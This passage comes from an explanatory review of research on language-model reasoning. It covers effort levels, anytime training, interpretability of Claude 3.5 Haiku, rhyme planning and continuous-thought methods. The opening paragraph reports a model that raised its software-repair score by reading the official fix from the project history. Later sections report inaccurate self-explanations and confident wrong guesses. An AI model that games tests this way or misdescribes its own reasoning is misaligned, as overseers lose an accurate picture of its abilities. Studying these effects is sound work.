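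Some apparent gains from higher effort came from the model looking up the answer. On 44 software repairs, GPT-5.6-sol's score rose from 61.4 per cent at low effort to 77.3 per cent at the highest. But the project's history contained the official fix, which the model read in 16 per cent of tasks at low effort and 75 per cent at the highest. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model scored 59.1 per cent at both levels.

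Effort made a much larger difference when the agents had to notice a fault in their tools. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) had agents measure a material's thermal properties with a simulator that omitted some physics, such as a glued joint in the sample. For each property, the agent gave a range that it was 95 per cent sure contained the true value. At its default effort, Claude Opus 5.5 identified the missing physics in 35 per cent of runs, and its ranges contained the true value 62 per cent of the time. At extra-high effort, these figures rose to 92 and 97 per cent, but the median output per run also rose, from 3,500 tokens to 47,000.

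More tokens did not help every model. Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 70,000 tokens per run, but its ranges contained the true value only 38 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Astra's did so 94 per cent of the time with 3,300 tokens per run, largely because it designed experiments in which the faulty simulator was still accurate. At maximum effort, 33 of Opus's 198 runs reached the experiment's cap on input tokens before submitting a result. With twice the allowance, 22 of those 33 submitted one.

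Other recent tests fit the same pattern of large early gains that then shrink:

- In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis for businesses, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 32.6 at low effort, 49.6 at medium, 55.5 at high and 59.5 at extra-high. Gemini 3.8 Flash peaked at medium.
- In *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), which uses particle-physics data, Opus 5.5 reached at most 11 per cent of the expert score at low effort. It averaged 36, 49 and 38 per cent at medium, high and maximum, but with only three runs at each level these three can't be told apart.
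- *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) asked which meaning a word has in a sentence. Extra effort added 0.6 points for GPT-5.5, which already scored 95.0 per cent, and over seven for the much weaker GPT-5 Nano.

Because the right amount of effort depends on the task, Sun and colleagues tried starting at the lowest effort level and retrying at the highest only after a failure. For every model and test, this matched or beat always using the highest level. However, the method needs a reliable way to check the answer, and part of the benefit comes from having a second attempt.

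### Training for a good answer at any moment

A user may not know in advance when they will need an answer. *Anytime* training therefore rewards a model for the answers it would give at many different stopping points. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) describes the goal as making the average reward over possible budgets b as high as possible:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim p(b)}\left[\, r(q, t_{\le b}) \,\right]$$

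Here q is the question, t≤b is the first b tokens of reasoning, and r is 1 if the answer drawn from them is correct. With four equally likely budgets of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, an attempt gets a reward of 1 if its answer is correct at every budget and 0.25 if it is correct only at 4,000.

Anytime training encourages early commitment as long as the answer is right. This is nearly the opposite of the Countdown reward of Gai and colleagues, which gives the largest bonus when forced answers are wrong at first and right later. Anytime training also differs from a length penalty, because it does not penalize reasoning that continues after a right answer unless that reasoning changes the answer.

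AnytimeReasoner, a 2025 method, cuts reasoning off at a randomly chosen token budget and trains a separate component to answer from the partial reasoning. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) measures how well models answer from partial reasoning by forcing answers on AIME and GPQA at fixed points between 200 and 1,600 tokens.

Models without such training can handle interruptions badly. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) found that GPT-OSS and Qwen3 sometimes abandoned their reasoning within a few tokens of an interruption. This behaviour, which the paper calls "panic", accounted for up to 80 per cent of the lost accuracy. In other cases, a model that had to answer at once kept reasoning inside the answer, so the user still had to wait.

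## Rhymes and diagnoses: candidates a model represents before it writes

When a user interrupts a model and demands an answer, the reply shows only the leading candidate at that moment, though the hidden state may have contained others. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

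### Finding a candidate and changing it

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for Haiku's neurons. It has 30 million units, called features, and only a few are active at once. They labeled each feature by looking at the passages that activate it, so a feature that responds mainly to passages about Texas is labeled "Texas". They could then trace which features strengthened which others as the model produced a particular output word.

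The trace describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers changed the activity of the same features in Haiku itself. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku normally answers "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, it answered "Sacramento". Haiku's answer evidently depended on an intermediate step, identifying the state, even though the state's name appears nowhere in the text.

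### "Rabbit" or "habit"

They also asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that starts "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, whereas a model that improvised would write most of the line before looking for a rhyme. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for the rhyme, which had activated the features for the two words.

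When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Haiku tended to end the line with "habit" instead. It also changed the earlier words, replacing the comparison that begins with "like" with wording such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The same kind of change at any other token did not affect the last word. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers switched on "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Haiku ended the line with that word 70 per cent of the time. After a first line that ended in "light", for example, "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme with "light".

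This is a small case of superposition, since the hidden states at one token encoded two candidates for the line's last word, though not two drafts of the whole line. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either their features didn't capture the plan or Haiku didn't make one.

### Two diagnoses and one question

The patient in the medical case is 32 years old and 30 weeks pregnant. She has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Haiku had to name the one other symptom worth asking about, and answered visual disturbances.

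That is a warning sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never mentions the condition, but features for it were active, driven mainly by the pregnancy and then by the blood pressure. Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts were also active. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Haiku's most likely question became whether the patient had lost her appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease.

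In both cases, a weaker candidate took over once the experimenters had removed the leading one, but this does not show that Haiku had compared them. A doctor would ideally ask a question whose answer helps to tell two diagnoses apart, whereas Haiku's question followed from pre-eclampsia alone. In another case, a man had swollen ankles and was short of breath, and Haiku asked about chest pain. That question helps to separate heart failure from a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, but Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the trace whether Haiku had compared the two.

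The researchers report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The substitute does not explain attention, the part of the network that moves information from one token to another. Some of the changes had to be unnaturally strong to have any effect. The cases show that such candidates can exist in one model, but not how common they are.

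### What counts as a plan

Other researchers had already predicted a model's later words from its hidden states. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that this is not enough to show planning. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, an observer can predict the next numbers, but the model doesn't need a plan to write them.

They therefore define planning by what the hidden state causes, and set two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word (forward planning). The same representation must cause the model to write earlier words that lead up to that word (backward planning). A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" before it writes "is". But it would have written "is" for any capital, so the representation of "Austin" fails the second condition.

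The choice between "a" and "an" is a simple test. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to pick the article before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tried this on Qwen-3 models of different sizes. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a". Results improved with size, and the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. On a similar task, smaller models computed that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so they represented the later word without choosing a verb to match it.

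The "accountant" features passed the causal test. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in models that had got the article wrong, including the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. Hanna and Ameisen suggest, but did not test, that next-token training gives models little reason to learn to choose the article this way, because the training text supplies the correct "an" anyway, much as it supplied the correct path in the star graphs.

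In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) had two models write 60 consecutive guesses at the heights of random British adults. Hidden states predicted the next few numbers well and distant ones poorly. As the list grew, predictions eight tokens ahead became much more accurate, and for Qwen-2.5-7B nearly perfect. The researchers interpret this as planning that strengthens as the model's own text accumulates. But they used greedy decoding, which can settle into a repeating pattern, and a repeating list is easy to predict whether or not the model plans ahead. They also did not alter the hidden states to see whether the numbers changed, which would have been a stronger test of planning.

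### Why the couplet studies disagree

Three studies from 2026 looked in open models for the kind of rhyme planning found in Haiku, and their conclusions seem to conflict. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present even in models as small as 1 billion parameters. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui find that only one of the 14 models they tested uses the rhyme stored at the line break. Hanna and Ameisen find little long-range planning.

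All three changed the rhyme inside the model and then looked at what it wrote. Maar and colleagues took the average hidden state over 85 first lines with one rhyme and subtracted the average for another. To move a couplet from a rhyme with "sick" to a rhyme with "pain", they added this vector at a single token:

$$v = 1.5\,(\bar{h}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{h}_{\text{sick}})$$

Ma and Rui instead copied a hidden state from one couplet into another. When a first line ended in "fright" but they inserted the hidden state from a version ending in "fear", the model ended the second line with "someone would appear".

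| Study | Models | Change at the last word of the first line | Change at the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Moves the rhyme in all of them | Strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion parameters | Moves the rhyme in most models from about 3 billion parameters | Clear effect only in Gemma-3-27B |

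The two studies' measurements agree where they overlap. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma2 9B, but both studies found the line break important in Gemma-3-27B. Copying the hidden state at the line break in that model produced the new rhyme in up to 63 per cent of couplets. The test used only five pairs of couplets, so the uncertainty range is 48 to 78 per cent.

Researchers disagree about what a change at the last word proves. If a model attends to "fright" only when it needs a rhyme, replacing "fright" will change the rhyme even though the model made no plan. Hanna and Ameisen found such a mechanism in Qwen-3. As the second line nears its end, features that mark the approaching line ending direct the model's attention to the end of the first line, where it retrieves the rhyme. A readable rhyme is also weak evidence of planning. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, Ma and Rui could read the coming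 rhyme from the hidden state at the line break, yet changing that state had almost no effect on what the model wrote.

A better test of planning is whether the middle of the line prepares for the rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. For example, if a model steered towards "-ight" had written "Soaring above bathed in a golden", the missing word is probably "light", even without the first line. Every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance. The models did about as well on lines steered towards a new rhyme, although the first line, and so the poem's subject, had stayed the same.

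Hanna and Ameisen's test was harder to pass. They left the first line in place and kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word. The model was no more likely to produce that rhyme after a line written under steering than after the original line, so they concluded that the wording of the steered line had not helped to set up the rhyme. But the steering itself pushes the model towards the new rhyme, which could hide a small effect of the wording.

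Both results are compatible with planning over a few words. "Bathed in a golden" is enough to bring back "light", whatever came earlier in the line. Hanna and Ameisen also found features in larger Qwen models that seem to prepare short phrases such as "in the night", though only in a small minority of couplets. The evidence therefore supports short-range planning in many models, but the best evidence for a plan that shapes a whole line still comes from Haiku.

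In most of this work, experimenters swap a single rhyme for another, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model keeps several candidates. Qwen-3 may not need to, because its features at the end of the first line represent sounds, such as "-ayed", rather than particular words. "Laid", "stayed" and "afraid" all remain possible without the model representing each one, and it can select one at the end.

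### Asking a model for its alternatives

Even if a model has several candidates, asking for them may not reveal them, because models' accounts of their own workings are not always reliable. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one. But its features showed that one path had estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit.

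In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can describe the range of answers they would give. Suppose a model is asked for the main city of France and answers Paris in three samples out of four, and Toulouse or Marseille in the rest. A good summary would mention all three cities and say that Paris is by far the most likely answer.

To score a summary, they drew 50 answers from the model, hid a word in a fresh answer and had a second model predict it. The second model did this once with the summary and once with the 50 answers. The closer the two predictions, the better the summary had captured the answers, so a lower score is better. For Qwen2.5-72B, the results were:

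| What the model gave as its summary | Score |
|---|---|
| Its single most probable answer | 91 |
| A direct reply to a request for all the possibilities | 94 |
| The same, after reasoning about the possibilities | 96 |
| A summary of 20 of its own sampled answers | 84 |

Asking a model to list the possible answers did slightly worse than having it give a single answer. On 36 per cent of questions, the summary the model wrote after reasoning listed several options although its samples all agreed. The single answer left out real alternatives on 46 per cent of questions. Four models trained to reason at length did no better when asked directly.

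Summarising samples worked for nearly all of the 20 models, but it took about 4.5 seconds instead of 1.6. The models could describe the spread of their answers after seeing samples, but not reliably without them. The score measures agreement with the model's own answers, whether or not they are true, but the better summaries also included the true answer more often than the single answer did (76.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent).

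### Training a model to return several answers

Developers normally reward a model for one correct answer, which gives it no reason to mention a second. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, changed the reward. They trained Qwen3-8B to reason once and then return three different answers, each with a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences:

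$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{3} c_i - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}(q_i - c_i)^2$$

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In one of their examples, the model gives tuberculosis a confidence of 0.40 and pneumonia and bronchitis 0.30 each. If exactly one of the three is right and those figures are the true chances, the reward averages 0.78. It would average only 0.60 if the model gave tuberculosis a confidence of 1 and the others 0, so the model gets a higher average reward for reporting the true chances.

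Puri and colleagues compared this with a model trained to give one answer and a confidence, which they sampled three times:

| Test | Training | Correct answers per set | Accuracy of a single answer | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | One answer | 0.65 | 55% | 1,378 |
| Medical diagnosis | Three answers | 0.77 | 43% | 510 |
| Trivia with missing information | One answer | 0.22 | 17% | 1,782 |
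| Trivia with missing information | Three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 622 |
| Programming | One answer | 0.89 | 27% | 518 |
| Programming | Three answers | 1.38 | 48% | 251 |

The new training produced more correct answers with fewer tokens on every test, but on diagnosis the accuracy of the first choice fell from 55 to 43 per cent. The large gain in programming is partly due to a weak baseline, because the original Qwen3-8B, when simply asked for three programs, already got the first one right 37 per cent of the time.

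Training for one answer seems to suppress alternatives. When Puri and colleagues asked the single-answer model for three diagnoses, an average of only 0.49 were correct. In a version without confidences, 30 diagnoses from the single-answer model included about four distinct ones, compared with eight from the multi-answer model.

The model's confidences were accurate on diagnosis but not on trivia. On trivia, its three confidences tended to add up to 1, leaving no chance that all three answers were wrong, even though one of them was right less than 30 per cent of the time. Because the model names and compares the candidates in its written reasoning, its success does not show that its hidden states represented them all beforehand.

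### Guessing or withholding an answer

A model that has no good candidate can also decline to answer. Whether it should depends on the penalty for a mistake. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one and declining scores zero, a model that is 40 per cent sure of tuberculosis loses 0.2 points on average by guessing. If wrong answers also score zero, it gains 0.4 points on average.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge on more than 40 topics, penalises wrong answers in this way. A score of 0 means a model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. When the test launched that November, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The company also takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and reports the share on which it guessed instead of declining, which it calls the "hallucination rate".

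Current models differ widely on this measure. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gives a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) gives 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. The difference in effort levels may matter, since more effort made gpt-oss-20b guess more often on SimpleQA.

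A model can have a low rate and still answer few questions correctly. In one set of results from Artificial Analysis, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1 per cent, which it could achieve by declining almost every question. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67 per cent, and an overall score of 43. The score is right answers minus wrong ones, so it must have given about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions. That means it answered incorrectly, rather than declining, on nearly three-quarters of the questions it missed.

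Haiku's features suggest one reason a model guesses. Lindsey and colleagues found features that represent being unable to answer. These are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, Haiku replied that it did not know. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous one that he did not write. Karpathy's name had weakly activated features for a known answer, although Haiku did not have the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer.

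## Continuous thoughts: trying to keep several paths in one hidden state

A hidden state can represent more than one candidate, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's did when "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break. The model then has to pick one token, and its next input is the vector (list of numbers) for that token alone, although later passes can still use the earlier hidden state. Some researchers have therefore tried skipping this choice and having the model pass a vector of its own from one step to the next. This "continuous thought" might carry several candidates forward at once.

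### Two ways to leave out the pick

The best-known design is Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Coconut uses the model's last hidden state as the next input, without converting it to probabilities and choosing a token. After a fixed number of these continuous thoughts, the model switches back to ordinary tokens and writes its answer.

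A pretrained model has not been trained on inputs like these, so it needs further training. Hao and colleagues began with written solutions and removed their steps in stages. In the first stage, one continuous thought replaced the first written step. In the next, two thoughts replaced the first two steps, and this continued until no written reasoning remained. (For arithmetic, they used two thoughts per step.) Only the remaining text counted towards the training loss, so a thought had to help the model predict that text but didn't have to reproduce the step it replaced.

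The main test, ProsQA, uses chains of made-up categories. Suppose that every florp is a gint, every florp is a hask, every gint is a moop, and Tom is a florp. Is Tom a moop or a tarn? He is a moop, because he is a gint and every gint is a moop. Knowing that he is also a hask leads to neither answer. The real questions have many more categories and take three to six steps. With Coconut, the small model GPT-2 got 97.0 per cent right. When it was trained to write out its reasoning instead, it got 77.5 per cent right, and its mistakes often came from following a wrong branch or inventing a link.

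Hao and colleagues also made the model switch to words early, to see which category it would name. In one question, the first step had four possible categories. After one thought, the most probable was "lempus", at 0.33. After two, it was "rorpus", at 0.87, on a different branch. A model that had written "lempus" after its first step would already have left the branch containing "rorpus". Hao and colleagues interpret this as breadth-first search, which extends every branch by one step before going further along any of them. They suggest that waiting helps because a category near the end of a chain has few onward links and is easier to judge.

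These figures do not show that the model was following several branches, however. They are next-token probabilities, and an ordinary model also spreads its probability over several words when it is uncertain.

Soft Thinking, which another group released in 2025, needs no training. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, describe how it works. The model computes its next-token probabilities as usual, but instead of picking a token it multiplies each token's vector e by the token's probability p and adds up the results:

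$$\tilde{e} = \sum_k p_k \, e_k$$

Suppose the only plausible tokens are "add", with a probability of 0.6, and "divide", with a probability of 0.4. Let the vector for "add" be (1, 0) and the vector for "divide" be (0, 1). (Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries.) The next input is 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0.4). Greedy decoding would have used (1, 0), which leaves out "divide". In practice, the method mixes only the most probable tokens. When the marker that ends the reasoning becomes the most probable token, the model goes back to ordinary tokens and writes its answer.

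### Searching a graph breadth-first

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) made the theoretical case for continuous thoughts in *Reasoning by Superposition*. They studied graph reachability, in which a model gets a list of arrows, a starting node and two candidate nodes, and has to identify which candidate the arrows lead to from the start. They worked out suitable weights by hand to prove that a two-layer transformer can solve this problem with continuous thoughts.

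In their design, the first layer labels each arrow with the nodes at its two ends. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every arrow that starts at a node it already contains, and adds the node at the other end. A filter then removes noise and gives all the nodes equal weight. After c steps the thought is

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

where V_c is the set of nodes within c steps of the start, |V_c| is their number, and u_v is the vector for node v. This is superposition in its purest form, because the thought is literally the sum of its candidates.

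A small graph has the arrows A → B, A → C, B → D, C → E, E → F and G → H. The model has to determine whether F or H can be reached from A.

| Thought | Nodes in the sum | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 1 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.58 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.45 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 0.41 |

F is in the third thought and H is not, so the answer is F. A model reasoning in words might write A, B, D, reach a dead end, and have to go back.

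The number of thoughts needed is at most the graph's diameter, which is the greatest distance, in edges, between any two connected nodes. For written reasoning in a transformer with a fixed number of layers, the best known method needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of nodes. For a graph with 100 nodes and a diameter of 5, that means at most 5 thoughts, compared with on the order of 10,000 tokens. However, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved that written reasoning needs so many steps. Their design also requires a hidden state with at least as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens, because each token needs its own direction that does not overlap with any other.

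Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA questions of three or four steps, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Its accuracy was almost perfect with continuous thoughts and about 75 per cent with written reasoning. Even a 12-layer model that wrote its reasoning reached only 83 per cent. With continuous thoughts, the two-layer model's search was less even than the one in the proof. It started broadly, giving arrows on the correct path only slightly more attention than other reachable arrows at the first step (2.54 against an average of 2.12). It had narrowed by the fourth step, when arrows on the correct path got 2.23 and reachable arrows overall averaged 0.29.

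### Why training can leave several paths open

Surprisingly, the model learned to keep other paths even though its training data showed only one correct path per graph. A follow-up by largely the same team, *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), explains this with a simplified model. A single number, μ, sets how strongly a thought attends to the arrows that leave its nodes. The search makes no progress if μ is zero, and if μ is very large, the node with the most incoming arrows far outweighs the others.

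For example, suppose two arrows from already explored nodes lead to one new node and only one arrow leads to another. Leaving out a scaling factor, the new nodes' scores are 2μ and μ. With μ at 1, the softmax splits the probability between them 73 to 27. With μ at 5, the split is 99.3 to 0.7, so the model has in effect committed to the first node because more arrows lead to it, which has nothing to do with the destination.

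During training, μ changes at a rate proportional to

$$d_{\text{next}} - F(\mu)$$

Here d_next is the number of arrows from explored nodes to the correct next node, and F(μ) is the average of the same count for every node, weighted by the model's current probabilities. As μ grows, probability shifts towards well-connected nodes and F rises, until F equals d_next and μ stops growing. The model learns to follow arrows but stays uncertain between branches, because the correct node is often not the best-connected one. If it always were, μ would grow without limit.

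A training loss that accepts any reachable node has the same effect, because it doesn't penalize the model for putting all its probability on one of those nodes. When Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model on single paths, a measured proxy for μ rose and then levelled off after about 125 passes through the data, as predicted. With a loss that accepts any reachable node, the proxy kept rising.

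The proof leaves out a good deal, since it assumes that the first layer already works and replaces the usual attention formula with a simpler one. Still, it gives a specific reason why the choice of training target could make the same network either commit early to one path or keep several.

### The most probable token takes over

Large pretrained models are a different matter. Wu and colleagues tried Soft Thinking on three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, using eight tests of mathematics, science and programming. These are the average scores:

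| Model | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling | Soft Thinking | Soft Thinking with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.6% | 78.5% | 72.1% | 79.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.6% | 82.4% | 80.1% | 83.0% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.9% | 83.0% | 79.2% | 83.4% |

Plain Soft Thinking did worse than sampling on all three. To find out why, Wu and colleagues ran QwQ-32B three times at the same steps, once with the mixed input, once with only its most probable token and once with only its second most probable token. The mixed input led to nearly the same predictions as the most probable token alone, while the second most probable token often led to completely different ones.

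That could mean that the top token usually made up nearly all of the mixture. So they also picked points where the two leading tokens led the reasoning in different directions, and fixed the mixture at 0.6 to 0.4. They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to its intermediate layers, to see which words each layer favoured. Over the first two or three layers, words that fitted either token became more prominent. After that, the top token's words took over and the runner-up's faded, so the model had dropped one path before it finished a single pass.

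If the top token always dominates, Soft Thinking is roughly equivalent to greedy decoding, and its reasoning was closer to greedy reasoning than sampled reasoning was. Wu and colleagues attribute its poor scores to this. Their explanation fits the results for two of the models better than those for QwQ-32B, where greedy decoding did slightly better than sampling and Soft Thinking did worse than both.

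Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They ran QwQ-32B on 500 competition maths problems and replaced the mixed input with its most probable token at every fiftieth step. The hidden states barely changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

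One reason is that the mixtures held little beyond their top token. Their average spread was about that of a 96 to 4 split between two tokens. When a mixture was more evenly split, it was often between prepositions or punctuation marks, such as "(" and "{", rather than between approaches to the problem.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues therefore also gave the leading tokens equal weight, but the hidden states still came to resemble those for a single token by the middle layers. Equal mixtures of three tokens did lower accuracy, from 97.1 to 94.0 per cent, and made the reasoning about a quarter longer. The extra tokens evidently interfered with the reasoning, even though the model did not pursue them as alternatives.

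### Removing the thoughts

Coconut's models were at least trained to use continuous thoughts. To test whether such models need the thoughts, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models on ProsQA, removed the thoughts, and checked which of the two candidate answers each model gave the higher probability.

| Model | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 99.0% | 99.0% |
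| SmolLM2-135M | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 100.0% | 100.0% |

No model lost more than one point. The logit lens results were consistent with this. In a GPT-2 that wrote its reasoning, the next category on the path was the most prominent at each step. In the Coconut version, the final answer was already the most prominent at the first thought and remained so. The model had worked out the answer while reading the question, and the thoughts mostly copied it forward, an early commitment that was harmless on this test.

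The original Coconut paper had already contained a hint of this. Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 in several other ways for comparison:

| Training | ProsQA | School arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Answers only | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| Coconut | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Same stages, blank "pause" tokens instead of thoughts | 96.6% | 24.1% |
| Same stages, nothing instead of thoughts | 95.5% | 21.6% |

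On ProsQA, nearly all of the gain came from removing the written steps in stages. This probably gave the model a series of problems, each slightly harder than the last, much as hiding part of the path helped on the star graphs. Coconut's 20-point lead over written reasoning is therefore poor evidence for superposition.

On arithmetic, Coconut scored at least 10 points higher than the two versions without continuous thoughts. But arithmetic mostly requires one calculation after another, and feeding a hidden state back gives the network extra steps for this whether or not it keeps alternatives open. Coconut also scored almost 9 points below written reasoning on these problems.

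Models trained from scratch behaved differently. In one run, a two-layer model's accuracy on a simplified ProsQA fell from 94.5 to 13.8 per cent when Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed its thoughts. At intermediate steps, the correct next node was the most prominent, but the other possible next nodes kept a substantial share of the probability. Over three runs for each number of layers, the average results were:

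| Layers | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 96.9% | 33.2% |
| 8 | 83.4% | 67.9% |
| 12 | 71.7% | 54.4% |

The shallow models clearly relied on their thoughts, but it is harder to say how much. Guessing between the two candidates would score 50 per cent, so a score of 13.8 means that the model either gave another answer or systematically chose the wrong candidate. Removing the thoughts must therefore have disrupted its answering as well as depriving it of information. The deeper models relied on their thoughts less, presumably because they had enough layers to find some answers directly.

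This is the best evidence that a trained model uses superposition, but it comes from a two-layer toy model that can only answer questions about small graphs. The model has about 15 million parameters and a vocabulary of 40 tokens. Nobody has removed only the wrong branches from its thoughts to test whether the model also depends on them. The tests on QwQ-32B, a full-scale model, found no sign that mixed inputs led it to follow several lines of reasoning.

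### Why the alternatives disappear

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues blame next-token training for the collapse in pretrained models. The training text always contains one particular next token, so a model does best when it puts its probability on that token. To test this, they gave equal mixtures of randomly chosen tokens to Pythia-1B, a model with public copies saved at many points during training. In the fully trained model, the logit lens showed the probability narrowing sharply in the final layers, but with random weights it stayed spread out. Across the saved copies, the narrowing appeared gradually as training went on.

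The experiment shows that training causes models to settle on one token, but other candidates may still survive in earlier layers. The final layers exist to predict the next token, so a confident prediction there doesn't rule this out. The results for QwQ-32B are stronger evidence that the alternatives are lost, because its mixtures had already collapsed by the middle layers. Settling on one token also seems avoidable, since small models that learned ProsQA first with written reasoning and then with continuous thoughts still represented several candidate nodes.

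For models trained from scratch, the width of the hidden state mattered more than the number of layers. A two-layer model's accuracy was 64.9 per cent with 64 entries per hidden state, 75.4 with 256, 91.6 with 384 and 96.7 with 768. With 64 entries, going from 2 to 12 layers raised accuracy only to 68.3 per cent. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues kept models at about 15 million parameters, a wide two-layer model reached 96.0 per cent and a narrow 12-layer model reached 72.4.

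This is roughly what the theory predicts, since candidates added together in a narrow vector overlap and become hard to tell apart. But width cannot explain why fine-tuned GPT-2 did not use its continuous thoughts. Its hidden states have 768 entries, as many as those of the two-layer model that succeeded, and QwQ-32B's have 5,120.

### Sampling several tokens and merging them

Wu and colleagues' remedy was to add random noise to the probabilities before mixing, so that the top token does not always dominate and two runs can differ. This beat ordinary sampling on all three models, but only by 0.4 to 1.1 points (last column of their table).

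*Multiplex Thinking* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds the randomness in another way. At each step, the method draws K tokens independently, usually three, and merges their vectors into one input, weighted by the model's probabilities. This mixes different tokens mainly when the model is unsure. If "add" has a probability of 0.95 and "divide" 0.05, all three draws are the same 86 per cent of the time, and the step is then equivalent to ordinary sampling. At 0.6 and 0.4, they are the same only 28 per cent of the time, and otherwise the input contains both tokens.

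Random draws also make reinforcement learning possible. Plain Soft Thinking produces the same reasoning every time it gets the same question, so there are no different attempts to compare. In Multiplex Thinking, the probability of a merged token is the product of the probabilities of its K draws, and training can make successful combinations more likely. Tang and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters in this way and tested them on six sets of maths problems. These are some of the results for the larger one:

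| Method | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 16.0% | 42.4% | 71.6% | 35.8% |
| Written reasoning, with reinforcement learning | 17.1% | 44.7% | 74.1% | 37.7% |
| Soft Thinking with noise | 19.1% | 47.9% | 76.5% | 40.3% |
| Multiplex Thinking, no training | 19.6% | 48.6% | 76.4% | 40.5% |
| Multiplex Thinking, with reinforcement learning | 19.7% | 50.7% | 78.0% | 41.6% |

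Most of the gain over written reasoning appeared before any training, and Soft Thinking with noise did almost as well. For the smaller model, the full method scored only about one point higher on average than written reasoning trained with the same reinforcement learning.

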